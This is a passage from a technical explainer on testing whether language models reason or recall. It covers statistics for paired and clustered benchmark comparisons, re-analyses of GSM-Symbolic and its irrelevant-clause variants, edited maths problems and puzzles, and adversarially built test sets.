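where the numbers in brackets count the ways to choose 8, 9, 10 and 11 problems out of 11. Doubling this to allow for an equally lopsided result in the other direction gives a p-value of about 0.23. A drop of 5 points on 100 problems is therefore quite compatible with no effect. With 80 losses and 30 gains on 1,000 problems, the drop is again 5 points, but the p-value is below 0.00001.

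A confidence interval is more informative than the p-value. The usual approximation for the standard error of the drop is

√(losses + gains − (losses − gains)² / n) / n,

which gives 3.3 points for the 100 problems and 1.0 for the 1,000. The 95% intervals run from a gain of about 1 point to a loss of 11 in the small test, and from a loss of 3 to a loss of 7 in the large one. Treating the two scores on 100 problems as unrelated would have given a standard error of 4.7 points, so pairing makes the same data more precise. Ordinary variation between runs does not bias the comparison, provided that the tester includes every problem.

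### Why 50 variants are not 50 problems

The calculation for 1,000 problems assumes that they are independent, so it would be wrong for 20 problems with 50 variants each. A model that misunderstands how the pears come in bags will probably fail most variants of Mara's problem, so after the first few failures, the rest add little information. The same is true of successes. Other researchers later re-ran GSM-Symbolic and found that for 56 of the 100 templates, Gemma2-27b-it got all 51 versions right or all 51 wrong. If each answer had independently had an 88% chance of being right, which was roughly the model's overall accuracy, this would have happened for fewer than one template in 100.

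Statisticians call such related observations a cluster. Let ρ be the correlation between two answers from the same template. With m variants of each template, n answers carry roughly as much information about average accuracy as

n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

independent ones. The published results allow an estimate of ρ. Phi-3-mini's scores varied less than the coin-toss formula predicts because every set contained the same 100 templates, some of them reliably easy and some reliably hard. Its observed variance was about 55% of the predicted one, and the missing 45% is an estimate of ρ. The 5,000 problems are then worth about 220 independent ones.

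Writing more variants of each template would hardly help. With ρ = 0.45, even an unlimited number of variants from 100 templates would give no more precision than about 222 independent problems. A tester who wants more certainty about arithmetic problems in general needs more templates.

### A re-analysis with a mixed model

Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, took account of the clusters. They re-ran 20 of the open-weight models on the originals and the variants and fitted a mixed model, which is a statistical model that combines an effect common to all the data with effects specific to each cluster. If p is the chance of a right answer, theirs is

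log(p / (1 − p)) = a + b × V + u,

where V is 0 for an original and 1 for a variant, and u is a separate adjustment for each template. The adjustment absorbs the fact that some problems are harder than others, so b measures the effect of the new names and numbers within a template.

Długosz and colleagues at first fitted this formula once for each language model, but several of these fits did not reach a stable answer. The p-values from a single fit also rely on the estimates being normally distributed. The researchers therefore switched to repeated fits, which avoid both problems. They drew 100 templates at random from the full set of 100, allowing repeats, and fitted the formula to all versions of those templates. They did this 2,000 times. The variation in b between fits shows how much the result depends on which problems happened to be in the test.

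Eight of the 20 models showed a significant drop. With 20 tests at the 5% level, chance alone would produce about one significant result, so the researchers also applied the Holm correction, which multiplies the smallest p-value by 20, the next by 19 and so on. This raised Phi-3.5-mini's p-value from 0.013 to 0.25. Only phi-2's drop, from 60.0% to 39.7%, stayed significant.

Nineteen of the 20 models nevertheless did worse on the variants, and the average change was a drop of 5.3 points. These results are not independent, because all the models answered the same 100 original questions. If those happened to be easier than their variants, every model would tend to do worse. Still, the pattern suggests that the variants were harder for these models, although the test was too small to establish this for most of them individually.

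The re-run also casts doubt on two of the four significant differences that Ivanova and colleagues found. In Mirzadeh and colleagues' table, Gemma-7b and its instruction-tuned version have exactly the same average and standard deviation on the variants, although Gemma-7b scored 17 points higher on the originals. The two versions of Llama3-8B also share their figures. It looks as if somebody copied results from one row to the other. Gemma-7b dropped by 24 points in the published results and by 0.3 in the re-run, while the base version of Llama3-8B gained 14 points in the published results and lost 7.6 in the re-run. Długosz and colleagues attribute the differences between the two studies mainly to changes in model versions, but copying is a simpler explanation for these cases.

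Długosz and colleagues tested no proprietary models, no models with more than 27 billion parameters (adjustable weights) and none of the newer models. They also left out NoOp. Their findings therefore don't apply directly to GPT-4o or o1-preview, let alone to current systems.

### Larger numbers as a confound

Changing the numbers in a problem makes it unfamiliar, but it can also make the arithmetic harder. Ivanova and colleagues noticed this in the template that Mirzadeh and colleagues use as their illustration. The original problem has 62 toys, 14 of them bouncy balls. In the template, the total ranges from 100 to 500 and the number of balls from 85 to 200, so it cannot produce the original problem.

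To estimate the effect, Ivanova and colleagues measured how often two small models added numbers of various lengths correctly. From this they calculated that Phi-3.5-mini would get all the arithmetic in the toy problem right 82.1% of the time with the template's ranges and 86.6% with ranges closer to the original. The difference of 4.5 points is most of the 5.9 points the model lost on the variants overall. For Llama3-8B, however, the calculated difference was only 0.8 points. The calculation also covers only one template, so it cannot show whether the other 99 have the same fault.

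Długosz and colleagues checked all of them. The whole numbers in the variants were larger than those in the originals. At the point where the two distributions differed most, the share of numbers up to that size was 12 percentage points lower in the variants. To see whether this mattered, the researchers scored each problem by adding up the base-10 logarithms of its numbers. Mara's original problem, with 12, 3 and 4, scores 2.2. With 85, 13 and 24, it would score 4.4. They then added this score to the mixed model. Four of the eight language models with a significant drop did significantly worse as the score rose, and for four of the eight the drop was no longer significant once the score was included.

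After the correction, gemma-2b's drop in accuracy was no longer statistically significant, but its estimated size barely changed. The odds of a right answer on a variant were 0.42 times those on the original before the correction and 0.49 times after it, while the p-value rose from 0.030 to 0.081. For Phi-3.5-mini, the odds ratio rose from 0.33 to 0.59, so large numbers are a much better explanation for that model's drop.

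The clearest evidence comes from a test in which the models wrote a short Python program for each problem and a computer did the arithmetic. Phi-2, which had lost 20 points on the variants, now scored 63.0% on the originals and 66.6% on the variants. It could set up the new problems as well as the old ones, so its difficulty was evidently with calculation. Results for some other models are harder to interpret. When the researchers reworded the worked examples, Llama3-8B showed no significant drop on the variants, but its accuracy on the originals fell from 55% to 21%, partly because it often gave no answer.

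### The reply from Mirzadeh and colleagues

In a revised appendix, Mirzadeh and colleagues defend their choice of numbers. They counted the digits in the final and intermediate answers and concluded that the range had not grown significantly, though they acknowledge that the variants have more three-digit answers. They also checked the equations that Gemma2-9b-it wrote in its solutions and found that 98.9% were correct on GSM8K and 98.3% on the variants.

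That small difference builds up over a solution. If a problem takes four equations, the chance of getting them all right falls by 2.3 points, from 95.7% to 93.4%. Mirzadeh and colleagues reported a drop of 7.9 points for this model, and arithmetic would explain less than a third of it. In the re-run by Długosz and colleagues, the drop was only 3.4 points, and arithmetic could explain most of it.

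The two sides disagree about what the 100 originals represent statistically. Mirzadeh and colleagues used a one-sample t-test, which treats a model's score on the originals as an exact figure and tests whether the average of the 50 new scores differs from it. o1-preview scored 96.0% on the originals and averaged 92.7% on the new sets. Because there are 50 new sets, the standard error of that average is only 0.26 points, so the difference is almost 13 standard errors. But the originals are just one more set of 100 problems. Scores on single sets had a standard deviation of 1.8 points, so a score of 96.0% is 1.8 standard deviations above the average, which is not very unusual. Mirzadeh and colleagues acknowledge that their results are not significant under Ivanova and colleagues' assumptions, and that they should have explained their own assumptions more clearly.

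They defend those assumptions with an argument about what reasoning is. A pupil who can do primary-school problems but not secondary-school ones will score 50% on a test with equal numbers of both. It would be misleading to describe this pupil as having a 50% chance on each question. In the same way, a true reasoner that solves a problem should always solve it when only the names change, and one that fails should always fail:

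P(variant right | original right) = 1

P(variant right | original wrong) = 0.

Gemma2-9b did not meet this standard, and the researchers report a similar pattern for other models. The standard is a form of the invariance that any answer-preserving edit tests, and they are right that an average score can hide violations of it. However, an occasional slip also violates it. Mirzadeh and colleagues admit that people's answers vary too, though they believe these vary very little on problems this simple. Failing the standard shows that a model is not perfectly consistent, but not whether it matches patterns or reasons and sometimes miscopies a number.

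### Repeating the test with checked clauses

These statistical objections don't explain the NoOp result, which is too large to be chance and has little to do with the size of the numbers. The more serious objection is that some of the clauses may be relevant. Someone who mentions that five kiwis were small might want the listener to leave them out. If so, a model that answers 185 has interpreted an odd question differently from the researchers, and its reasoning may be sound.

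Mirzadeh and colleagues did not release the NoOp problems, so nobody else can check them. For a replication in March 2026, independent testers made their own by taking 1,000 GSM-Symbolic problems, ten from each template, and having Claude Opus 4.6 write a distractor clause for each, using the published examples as a guide. This produced 945 usable problems. Across all 945, GPT-4o's accuracy fell by about as much as in the original study, and Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 also did worse.

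The testers then had GPT-5.5 classify each of the 945 clauses as irrelevant, ambiguous or relevant, and it classified only 117 as irrelevant. On the problems with those 117 clauses, all three models scored within about 2 points of their results without a distractor, and none of the differences was distinguishable from zero. The testers concluded that the original drop occurred because the models reasonably treated the extra information as if it were there for a purpose.

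Some of the rejected clauses deserved rejection. One stated that a review had reclassified three of a basketball player's three-point baskets as two-pointers, which would change his total. A model that adjusts the total is right, but the unfiltered test would mark it wrong. Faulty marking therefore explains part of the large drop on unfiltered problems.

But the filter may also have removed the clauses that a good test needs. A good distractor is one that a solver might wrongly use in a calculation, and a model acting as auditor may be inclined to call that same clause ambiguous. The audit passed a remark that some of the boys in a problem were siblings of some of the girls, which few solvers would try to use in a calculation. It rejected a remark about last month's sale price, which resembles the inflation clause that misled o1-preview. Yet it passed one about days off in an earlier month,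 which is irrelevant for much the same reason as the sale price.

Claude Opus 4.6 also audited the clauses and passed 36% of them, compared with GPT-5.5's 12%. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's κ, was 0.32, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Some of the disagreement comes from a difference in strictness. If κ refers to the decision to keep or reject a clause, two auditors with such different pass rates could not have scored above 0.40, so they may have ranked the clauses fairly similarly. The drop was also indistinguishable from zero on the larger set that Opus passed, which eases the concern about sample size. However, Opus had written the clauses and was one of the models tested, and it is unlikely to be misled by a clause it has already recognised as irrelevant.

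The 117 problems are enough to rule out a 30-point drop on clauses of this kind, but not a small drop. If a model lost three answers and gained one, the drop would be 1.7 points, with a 95% interval from a gain of 1.6 to a loss of about 5. Some of the problems share a template, which would widen the interval. The new clauses may also differ from the ones Mirzadeh and colleagues wrote. In an audit, 88% of Claude's clauses failed, but that does not show how many of theirs would.

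### Mistake or reasonable reading

The published NoOp examples give the ambiguity explanation only limited support. Two are clear, since small kiwis still count as kiwis and Liam's question is about what he should pay now. In a third, less clear example, the question is how much more ten loaves cost than ten muffins "if we plan to donate" some of each. Both o1 models left out the donated items. The researchers marked this wrong, but a solver could take the "if" to mean that the donation should affect the calculation.

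The experiment with worked examples is stronger evidence against ambiguity as the explanation, at least for small models. Eight solutions that ignore a distractor clause show how to treat the ninth problem. If Llama3-8B and Phi-3 had merely been unsure what the questioner wanted, these examples should have helped, but they did not. Ivanova and colleagues point out that this result is also awkward for the original conclusion, because a model good at matching patterns should have picked up this one.

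Qu and Gomes (2026), in *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility*, rebuilt the NoOp problems with human checking. They also wrote neutral "filler" clauses of the same length and with the same numbers, which they describe as less distracting. Comparing the two separates the effect of a clause's content from the effect of adding text and another number. By altering the internal activity of Llama-3.3-70B, they traced the failures to the stage at which the model selects which operations to perform. Strengthening some of the components that opposed the wrong plan corrected about half of the failures, so the model could evidently work out the intended answer in those cases. This does not show whether its first plan was a mistake or a different reading of the question, since both would appear at the planning stage.

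Newer models can also make mistakes on distractors written by people. *BanglaMATH* (2025) added irrelevant details by hand to 60 school problems in Bangla, 20 for each of three school years. The accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3 fell significantly as the number of distractors increased. The test is small, however, and the same doubt about ambiguity applies.

A paired version of the test could separate the two explanations. The tester would keep the tempting clause but make the question unambiguous, for example by asking how many kiwis Oliver has "counting kiwis of every size". A model that subtracts the five small kiwis only in the original version probably took the clause as a hint, while a model that subtracts them in both versions has made a mistake. Several people who have not seen the models' answers could judge whether each clause is relevant, so that no single auditor decides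 which problems count. The tester could then report the drop in accuracy separately for the clauses they agree on and the clauses they dispute.

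## Edits that change the right answer

An edit that changes the right answer can show that a model ignored the edited detail, as with the plums in Mara's problem. The model may have relied on memory, misread the problem or applied a familiar method without checking that it fits, and the tester has to work out which happened.

### Contrast sets and changed rules

Gardner and colleagues introduced contrast sets in 2020. Specialists made small changes to test questions from ten existing language benchmarks, usually so that the right answer changed. The researchers grouped each question with its edited versions and counted a group as solved only if the model got every version right. This is stricter than comparing average scores, because a model tested on one edit per question could score 90% on the originals and 90% on the edits but get both versions right for as few as 80% of the questions.

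In *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023), Wu and colleagues instead changed the rules of a task. One task was addition in base 9, which has no digit 9 and carries at nine instead of ten. In base 10, 25 + 16 is 41, but in base 9 it is 42. GPT-4 was nearly perfect at two-digit addition in base 10 and much worse in other bases. To check that the model understood the new rule, the researchers also asked simpler questions about it, such as which number comes next. Base 9 is harder for people too, so a lower score does not by itself show that a model was reciting. An answer of 41 is stronger evidence of reciting, because it is the base-10 answer.

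### When the old method stops working

In *MATH-Perturb*, Huang, Guo and colleagues (2025) tested whether models notice when a familiar method no longer applies. They took 279 of the hardest problems in MATH, a public collection from American school competitions, and had 12 doctoral students write two edited versions of each, changing as little text as possible. The original method still solves the simple version but not the hard one, and both have new answers. A second student checked each answer, and the researchers re-examined every problem on which o1-mini disagreed with the answer key.

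One original problem asks for all whole numbers n that satisfy

⌊n²/4⌋ − ⌊n/2⌋² = 2,

where ⌊x⌋ means x rounded down. If n is even, the left side is 0. If n = 2m + 1, it is m, so the only solution is 5. The hard version replaces 4 with 9 and 2 with 3, and asks for the smallest solution. The solver now has to consider three possible remainders instead of two, and finds 10 and 13, so the answer is 10. In 20 attempts, o1-mini failed five times, each time by listing all the solutions, as the original problem had asked.

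| Model | Original (%) | Simple edit (%) | Hard edit (%) | Errors on hard edits that repeat the original answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3 | 95.0 | 78.5 | 9 of 60 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5 | 91.0 | 78.1 | 10 of 61 |
| GPT-4o | 67.0 | 62.0 | 39.4 | 14 of 169 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.5 | 58.4 | 38.7 | 13 of 171 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 36.6 | 31.5 | 10.0 | 18 of 251 |

All 18 models scored 5 to 32 points lower on the hard versions than on the originals. The simple versions made much less difference, except to MetaMath-13B, a model specialised in mathematics. MATH has a training part, which developers may use, and a test part, which they should keep out of training. MetaMath solved 32.3% of the originals from the training part and 5.2% of those from the test part. On the simple versions, it solved 7.3% and 7.8%. Its advantage on the training problems disappeared when the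 details changed, which is strong evidence that it had memorised those problems.

The drop on the hard versions is more difficult to interpret, because the students made these problems harder on purpose, and a solver with no memory of the originals would also do worse on them. Huang and colleagues therefore looked at problems where a model had solved an easier version but failed the hard one, and compared its two solutions. From a hand check of 20 errors, they attributed 40% of o1-mini's failures and 25% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's to memorisation, meaning the model had kept an assumption or technique from the original. Even if they checked 20 errors for each model, the 95% confidence interval for o1-mini would run from about 22% to 61%.

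Some of Claude's errors on one problem illustrate the kind that was counted. Three of ten people at a round table are chosen at random, and the chance that they sit next to one another is 1/12. In the hard version, the three speak in a set order, and the second speaker must sit next to both the first and the third. When the three sit together, the second speaker is in the middle a third of the time, so the answer is 1/36. Claude sometimes reduced the new condition to "all three sit together" and answered 1/12. It failed 10 of 20 attempts, and three of those failures were of this kind.

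When a model gave the original answer to an edited problem, it had usually written a new solution that overlooked the change, rather than repeating a memorised one. Huang and colleagues found only one case in which a model's full response was the same for both problems.

### How to read a pair of results

The tester can sort the results by which versions the model solved. The counts below come from Huang and colleagues, who treated the easier problem as solved if the model got either the original or the simple version right.

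| Easier version | Hard version | o1-mini | GPT-4o | Possible explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 218 | 94 | The model adapted to the change, or already knew both problems |
| Right | Wrong | 56 | 113 | The model ignored the change, or the new problem was too hard for it |
| Wrong | Right | 1 | 16 | The edit made the problem easier for this model, or one of the results was luck |
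| Wrong | Wrong | 4 | 56 | The model cannot solve this kind of problem, so the pair reveals little about recall |

The most informative pairs are those where the model gets the original problem right and the edited one wrong, because the wrong answer can suggest what caused the error. Suppose the plum problem is given new numbers: "Mara has 10 pears and buys 3 bags of 5 plums." The right answer is 10. Recalling the original answer gives 24, applying the original method to the new numbers gives 25, and counting the plums gives 15. A reply of 17 would fit none of these and is probably an ordinary slip.

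The old answer is better evidence of recall than a new wrong answer because a slip is unlikely to produce it by accident. Bayes' rule makes this exact:

odds of recall after seeing the old answer = odds before × P(old answer | recall) / P(old answer | slip).

If recall produces the old answer 90% of the time and a slip produces it 2% of the time, seeing the old answer multiplies the odds of recall over a slip by 45. With a yes-or-no question, any wrong answer to the edited version is the old answer, so the factor is 1 and the odds don't change. Problems with many possible answers are therefore much better for telling recall from a slip. Even then, "recall" in the formula has to include cases where the model overlooks the edit and correctly solves the original problem, since this also gives the old answer.

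The share of errors that repeat the old answer also depends on how many other errors a model makes. Llama-3.1-8B gave the old answer on 18 of the 279 problems and o1-mini on 9, but these made up only 7% of Llama's errors and 15% of o1-mini's, because Llama made far more mistakes of other kinds. The higher share therefore doesn't show that o1-mini, the stronger model, relies more on memory. A tester should report the count as well as the share, because the share alone doesn't show how often a user would get the old answer.

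When Huang and colleagues put the original problem and its solution in the prompt, o1-mini corrected 24 of its answers to the hard versions and got another 24 wrong that it had previously got right. They attribute the new errors to the example misleading the model. But as with paraphrases, answers can also change between repeated runs of the same prompt. A model with 78.5% accuracy can switch between right and wrong on up to 34% of questions this way, and o1-mini switched on only 17%, so chance could explain all of the changes.

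### Famous puzzles made easy

An edit can also make a problem easier, which removes the main doubt about the hard versions in MATH-Perturb. In *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025) turned 97 well-known puzzles into "unpuzzles" by changing a few words or numbers in each so that the answer became obvious. In one puzzle, an island has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons, and whenever two of different colours meet, both change to the third colour. They can never all become the same colour, though proving this takes some mathematics. The unpuzzle has 15 purple chameleons instead of 13, so each purple one can meet a yellow one, and all of them end up maroon.

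| Model | Original puzzles (%) | Unpuzzles (%) | Wrong answers that nearly copy the old solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 93.8 | 62.9 | 20 of 36 |
| o3 | 87.6 | 74.2 | Not counted |
| o1 | 86.7 | 59.8 | 22 of 39 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 79.4 | 17.5 | 40 of 80 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 77.3 | 48.5 | 14 of 50 |
| GPT-4o | 75.3 | 19.6 | 31 of 78 |

All ten models did worse on the easy versions. Four people read the solutions and marked those that contained material from the original puzzle. For the eight models whose reasoning they could assess, 28% to 60% of wrong answers came with a solution almost identical to the original puzzle's. They left out o3 and DeepSeek R1, which often gave only a final answer, but report that these models' wrong answers usually matched the original puzzle's answer too.

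Some of the right answers also contained material from the original puzzles, which measuring accuracy alone would not reveal. On the chameleon unpuzzle, o1 worked through the original proof, found that it no longer ruled out all the chameleons becoming one colour, and answered yes without showing how they could.

To check that the models could handle the easy logic, Malek and colleagues rewrote 64 of the unpuzzles with a new setting. For example, the chameleons became football fans who switch teams when they meet. All nine models in this comparison did better on the rewritten versions, so the familiar wording had evidently caused some of their errors. GPT-4o rose from 33% to 52%, o1 from 50% to 59% and o3 from 75% to 80%.

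It may not have been the largest part, though. o1 still failed 41% of the rewritten problems, whose answers were supposed to be obvious. The football version is still recognisable as the chameleon puzzle, so the rewriting may not have removed the effect of memory. Some of the questions may also have been less clear than the researchers intended. Testing people on the same 64 problems would help separate these explanations.

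Two other studies used altered puzzles. *PHANTOM RECALL* (Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 149 variants of 25 puzzles. The models were close to perfect on the originals, but o3 solved only 59.7% of the variants, Gemini 2.5 Pro 58.4%, Claude Sonnet 4 54.4% and GPT-4o 29.5%. *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) introduced PuzzleTrivial, a set of 80 altered versions of ten puzzles. One describes Fibonacci's rabbits, whose numbers normally grow every month, but says that the first pair is "permanently infertile", so the right answer is that the population stays the same. A reasoning model, which writes out a long chain of thought before it answers, treated this as "temporarily infertile" and calculated the usual growth.

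Results differ on whether such reasoning helps. Malek and colleagues found that reasoning models generally did better on unpuzzles, and o3 did much better than GPT-4o on the variants by Mukhopadhyay and colleagues. On PuzzleTrivial, however, turning on extended reasoning lowered Claude 3.7 Sonnet's accuracy from 73.3% to 52.8% and Qwen3-32B's from 67.7% to 37.2%, though it made no difference to Gemini 2.5 Flash's. Comparing the same model with reasoning on and off is a fairer test than comparing o3 with GPT-4o. But PuzzleTrivial's 80 items come from only ten puzzles, and if each has eight variants, a model that gets every variant of two puzzles wrong will lose 20 percentage points.

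The newest models in these puzzle studies date from 2025, so their scores are not reliable estimates for current systems, which may also have seen the published variants in training.

### Unusual conditions and ambiguous questions

A model that overrides an unusual condition may be relying on memory, or it may be treating the condition as a mistake by the user. Jang and colleagues found reasoning models that explicitly treated a condition as a typo. On 34 competition problems with an unusual added condition, Qwen3-32B scored 29.6%. The best of three added hints, which stated that the problem contained no errors and that the model should follow the instructions, raised this to 42.6%. So the model could follow the condition in some of the cases it had failed, but its score remained far below the 72.8% it achieved on the original problems.

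Good edits of this kind are difficult to write. Jang and colleagues had a language model produce 450 variants of competition problems, and only 34 passed checks by o4-mini and a person. o4-mini itself scored 19.1% on the finished test. A model may be better at checking a supplied solution than at finding one, but such a low score is still a reason to have several people verify the answers.

Edits to riddles are even easier to get wrong. In one of Mukhopadhyay and colleagues' examples, a dog crosses a river on a hot, rainy day without using the bridge and "without getting a single fur wet". The original answer is that the river was frozen. The intended answer to the altered riddle seems to be that the dog is bald. To reduce ambiguity, the researchers rewrote the final question as a choice between the two. That narrows the possible answers, but neither is very plausible in such a strange story.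 They also revised questions when a model gave an unintended but logically valid answer, which is a useful safeguard if the tester applies it to every model.

### Changing a number and paraphrasing the same problem

If a model fails after an edit, the cause may be the new wording rather than the new answer. A tester can check this by editing each problem in two ways, once to change a number and once only to reword the text. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used this design in *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners*. Three reasoning models often gave the right answer to school problems before writing any reasoning, and the edits were meant to help show whether they had calculated the answers internally or remembered them.

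The researchers used 250 problems in 11 languages. For each model and language, they selected the problems the model had solved at least once in ten attempts without written reasoning. A program then changed one number in each problem, usually by 1 or 2, but left years, fractions and ordinals such as "3rd" alone. Gemini 2.5 Flash also paraphrased each original problem, and a program checked that all the numbers were still there.

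| How the model answers | After a number change | After a paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
| It works out the answer | New answer | Right answer |
| It recognises the problem and recalls the answer | Old answer | Right answer |
| It recalls the answer only from the exact wording | Unpredictable | Often wrong |

The number change is the more important of the two edits, since a model that recognises the problem in any wording can pass the paraphrase test by recalling the answer. After the number change, the old answer still appeared on 32% of the English problems when the largest model (32 billion parameters) wrote no reasoning, and on 20% when it did. On the paraphrases, the model was right 81% of the time without written reasoning and 99% with it. Liu and colleagues conclude that the models had memorised some answers but mostly recalculated.

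These rates overstate memorisation. A check with Gemini 2.5 Flash suggested that about 10% of the number changes had left the answer the same, so a match on those problems was correct. If the model got all of them right, the rate on the remaining problems falls from 32% to 24% without reasoning, and from 20% to 11% with it. Slips add to this as well. The results cover ten attempts at each problem, and if a single match was enough to count, a model with a 3% chance of hitting the old answer by accident on each attempt would do so at least once on

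1 − 0.97¹⁰ ≈ 26%

of the problems.

The check also can't confirm that an edited problem still makes sense. Liu and colleagues compared Gemini's answers to the original and edited problems, and took a low rate of agreement as confirmation that the edits worked and the problems were still solvable. But changing a number can make a problem absurd, for instance by leaving 25 children to form teams of 4. Gemini would probably give a different answer to that problem too, so the problem would pass the check. The tester needs to solve each edited problem independently and confirm that the answer makes sense.

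The paraphrase results also lack a baseline. The researchers chose problems that the model had already solved, so it would probably have scored below 100% on a second attempt at the original wording too. Paraphrasing may therefore not explain all of the drop from 100% to 81%.

### Removing information that the answer needs

An edit can also make a question's answer impossible to determine, so the model should no longer be able to answer it reliably. *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* (Clarke, Karn and colleagues, 2026) applied this kind of edit to questions from CLadder, a program that generates yes-or-no questions about cause and effect. A typical question describes which things influence which, gives some probabilities and asks whether a treatment would make an outcome more likely. The study includes GPT-5.6 Sol, a 2026 model.

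When Clarke and colleagues removed the background conditions and the description of what influences what, the accuracy of five leading models fell by only 0.6 to 4.2 points. When they removed one or all of the probabilities, the models still scored 11 to 21 points above the 50% expected from guessing. The researchers conclude that the models probably use superficial patterns learned from published CLadder questions.

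The small effect of removing the causal description may be due more to the questions than to the models. Clarke and colleagues found that for many of the questions, comparing the first two probabilities gives the right answer whatever the causal structure. Even a model that can reason about causes might make the same comparison and assume that nothing else interferes. Changing the causal structure so that the right answer became "no" instead of "yes" would reveal more.

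A model can also score above 50% with one probability missing by reasoning from the one that remains. If two probabilities are independent and evenly spread between 0 and 1, somebody who sees only one of them, p, can guess whether the other is larger and be right with probability max(p, 1 − p), which averages 75%. This can't explain scores above 50% when all the probabilities are removed, so the models must have used something else in the text. A simple statistical classifier trained on surface features of the questions reached 87%, so the questions do contain usable cues. That is a fault in the benchmark, but it doesn't show that the language models learned the same patterns from it.

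### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

The best-known argument about impossible test items concerns *The Illusion of Thinking*, by Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple (June 2025). They tested reasoning models on increasingly large versions of four puzzles and found that accuracy fell to zero beyond a certain size. Making a puzzle larger changes its answer but not its rules, so a model that understands the method should still be able to solve it. The researchers took the collapse as evidence of a basic limit on the models' reasoning.

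One of the puzzles was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the solver moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one at a time, without ever putting a larger disc on a smaller one. With n discs, the shortest solution has

2ⁿ − 1

moves. Fifteen discs take 32,767 moves, and at ten tokens per move the full list would take over 300,000 tokens, several times the limit on the models' output. Opus and Lawsen made this objection in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*. Lawsen had written it partly as a joke, with the language model Claude Opus as co-author, but Malek and colleagues consider some of its points legitimate. When Lawsen asked for a short program that would print the moves, models succeeded with 15 discs. This avoids the limit, although the program is a standard textbook exercise that a model could have memorised.

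The other objection, which is harder to answer, is that the test included river-crossing puzzles with no solution and scored every response to them as a failure, even though the right response was that the task is impossible. In this puzzle, pairs of people have to cross in a small boat, and nobody may be left with another pair's member unless their own partner is present. There is no solution with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three.

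Defenders of the original study replied that output limits could not explain the failures on smaller puzzles. Ten discs take 1,023 moves, or about 10,000 tokens. That was well within the limit, yet models were already failing at around that size. Giving models the method in the prompt hardly helped. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues repeated the tests later in 2025 in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, and their results partly supported both sides. Models still had trouble with about eight discs, but when given only solvable river-crossing puzzles, they solved ones with more than 100 pairs.

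Accumulated errors, which also lower scores on longer arithmetic problems, could cause such a collapse without any sudden loss of reasoning ability. The number of moves roughly doubles with each added disc, so a model that gets each move right 99.9% of the time will solve the puzzle in 77% of attempts with eight discs, 36% with ten and 2% with twelve.

Malek and colleagues found similar declines on tasks that need only a short final answer. In one task, the model had to pick which of four sets of true and false values made a logical formula true. As the formulas became more deeply nested, o1's accuracy fell from 100% to 35%, where guessing would give 25%. The length of the answer cannot explain that decline. The researchers attribute such failures partly to accumulated slips and copying errors, and partly to models guessing instead of working through the whole formula.

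## Test sets built by searching for failures

In most of the studies above, the researchers chose their edits before they saw any answers. A tester can instead choose questions based on the failures of one model, called the target model. People can write questions until the target model fails, or a program can discard questions from a pool if they are easy for the model, or a program can make small edits to a question until the model answers incorrectly. Each method produces a difficult test, but selecting questions this way makes the scores hard to interpret.

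### Writing questions until a model fails

In *Adversarial NLI*, Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) paid people to write statements that a natural language inference model would mislabel. Each writer received a short passage and one of three labels (definitely correct, definitely incorrect or neither), then wrote a statement that fit the label. The target model labelled the statement too, and the writer saw the probability it assigned to each label. If the model was right, the writer tried again, up to 5 times in the first round and 10 in later ones. If it was wrong, two other people checked the statement, and a third decided when they disagreed.

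One passage explained that melee weapons, unlike ranged weapons, are for hand-to-hand combat. The writer's statement was "Melee weapons are good for ranged and hand-to-hand combat", and the model wrongly accepted it. In *ANLIzing the Adversarial Natural Language Inference Dataset*, Williams, Thrush and Kiela (2020) later classified such questions by hand according to the kind of inference they need.

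Checking removed about half of the apparent failures. Over three rounds, the model disagreed with the writer on 18.5% of attempts, but the checkers confirmed an error on only 9.5%. The test sets contain only confirmed failures. In the first round, people wrote questions to fool BERT. For each of the next two rounds, the researchers trained stronger RoBERTa models, partly on the questions already collected, and had people write questions to fool those.

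In 2021, Kiela and colleagues extended the method with Dynabench, a platform for collecting such questions continuously. *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* (Bowman and Dahl, 2021) cites the argument in Dynabench's documentation that fixed benchmarks saturate (models approach the maximum score) and contain spurious cues.

### Filtering an existing pool

Adversarial filtering takes existing questions and keeps the ones a model gets wrong. The simplest version runs the target model once on every question. Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) studied a more elaborate version, AFLite, in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*.

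AFLite uses the target model to turn each question into a list of numbers representing what the model has extracted from the text. It then trains many simple classifiers on random parts of the data to predict answers from these numbers, and tests them on other questions. If enough classifiers get a question right, AFLite removes it as too easy. It repeats this with new classifiers until a pass removes few questions. Phang and colleagues trained the classifiers only on training data, so that the test questions could not influence them.

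The researchers repeated the filtering with each of 18 models as the target, on four datasets. In most cases, the first pass alone removed more than half of the test questions. Most of the models scored 80–90% on the full MNLI test, but none scored above 45% on the version filtered with the strongest model, where guessing would give about 33%.

### Searching over small edits

An automated search applies the same idea to variants of a single question:

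1. Propose a small edit.
2. Check that the edited question has the same meaning.
3. Give it to the target model.
4. Keep the edited question if the model fails, and otherwise propose another edit until the budget runs out.

In *MSCR*, Sun, Dai and Ye (2026) changed one word of a question at a time. Their program collects possible replacements from three sources: words with similar embeddings in the target model, synonyms from the dictionary WordNet, and words that a version of BERT predicts as likely in that position. It tries them one after another and stops when the target model's answer differs from its original one. A second language model then checks whether the new answer is wrong for the edited question.

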